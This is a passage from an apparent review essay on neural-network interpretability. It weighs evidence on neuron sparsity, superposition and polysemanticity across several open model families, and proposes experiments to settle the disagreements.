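| Dense model family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
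|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell as model size increased in all four families. In Gemma 3 it dropped from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose. Whether the larger models are sparser therefore depends on whether one measures the share or the number.

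The study also found that Tigges and colleagues' headline figure of 7.8% depends on which neurons are counted. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but left intact a shared expert that processes every token. Including that expert raises the share kept to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%. Both figures are lower than the share for any Gemma 3 model, so Tigges and colleagues' model remains fairly sparse.

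inneratom-ai also checked the router's effect in two other mixture-of-experts models. Expert neurons in these models looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with k-means, a simple clustering method, made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

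This evidence is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job, since 286,000 active neurons could each have a clear job. But even if the claim is true, it would be of limited use, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to explain one token. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained transformer but not in its MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Another is that the stream needs compression more than the neurons do. In the largest Gemma 3 model, for example, the 286,000 neurons that matter on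 a typical token all write to a stream with only 5,376 entries. Linsefors also notes that VPD, a method for splitting a network's weights into subcomponents, found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there were neurons.

This position would reconcile some of the evidence, because Elhage and colleagues' basic toy model is closer to a residual stream and most of Cammarata's evidence concerns neurons. But the position is still largely an argument about what would be efficient. The VPD result is the most direct evidence, but it depends on whether VPD finds every subcomponent the network uses.

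Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a network's weights would still be hard to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, treat neurons as polysemantic, but their main point also applies to perfectly clear units. Units are connected through the narrow residual stream, which creates "interference weights", connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two units that are never active together can have a large weight between them, so a researcher who reads a circuit from the weights alone might include a connection that the model never uses. Tracing activity on real inputs, as Tigges and colleagues did, avoids this mistake but describes only how the model processes those inputs.

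### What counts as one job

People in this dispute sometimes use the same words for different things. For example, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as having more features than dimensions. Two neurons could store exactly two features along diagonal directions, which would make both neurons polysemantic. Explaining away one messy neuron also doesn't rule out superposition.

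"One job" can refer to what activates a neuron or to what the neuron does. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron with apparently unrelated jobs, many of which turned out to be detecting that "boat" was about to appear. The tool had missed this because it analyzed only earlier text. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one asking who wrote the fourth Gospel (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). The neuron's inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its output shows one simple job, which its automated description does not mention.

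Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read neurons' outputs and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Some consistency is automatic, because an MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. But this does not explain why that vector so rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. However, the J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to single tokens. The results for facts were less clear-cut, because making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

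The number of jobs a neuron appears to have also depends on the threshold for weak activations. Cammarata's Titanic neuron activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines, so it has several related jobs, rather than one, if an audit includes weak activations. In small samples restricted to strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This doesn't conflict with the 90% figure, which counts neurons with one main job.

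Critics of the essay were partly asking for a different kind of understanding. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems easier. Tigges and colleagues later published data that address the first criticism better than the second. ARC's Jacob Hilton estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because a label for each neuron does not explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

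Usefulness is easier to measure than understanding. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without training anything new and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples but generally better than keyword searches. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods did. These results come from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the labs knows whether such techniques work on the labs' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some to carry over.

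### Experiments that would separate the two sides

The disagreement over neuron 4e:55 is factual and can be tested, since the original network is public. Researchers could show the network plain V shapes, cat faces with the V altered, and V-shaped objects that are neither cats nor cars. If Cammarata is right, the plain shapes should activate the neuron and altering the V should weaken its response to cats. If whiskers and headlights activate it without any V, the 2020 account was right. For the car circuit, researchers could change the combined pattern across the dog neurons and check whether any later neuron responds to it as it would to a car.

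One neuron doesn't show what is typical, and people easily invent links between unrelated things after the fact. A fairer test would show a judge a neuron's main function and four candidates for its second function, one real and three taken from other neurons in the same layer. The judge should pick the real one about a quarter of the time if networks assign concepts to neurons arbitrarily, and much more often if neurons take on related functions. To avoid arguments about the cutoff for weak activations, researchers would have to fix it in advance and report results for several cutoffs.

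Researchers could check whether the features that share a neuron are related, without relying on a judge, by measuring how often they appear in the same text. Superposition causes the least interference when these features rarely appear together, so unrelated features that share a neuron should co-occur no more often than chance. Related features should usually co-occur more often than that. Researchers could also train the same network from several random starting points. If the features are grouped arbitrarily, the groupings should differ each time.

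Researchers could test whether neurons or SAE features are the better unit for explaining a whole model by replacing every activation in a layer with values simulated from written descriptions. They would do this once for neurons and once for features, keeping the total length of the descriptions the same. Tigges and colleagues' 73% figure suggests that neurons might do well. But errors that are harmless in one neuron could add up across thousands, and the weak activations that the descriptions leave out would then affect the result too.
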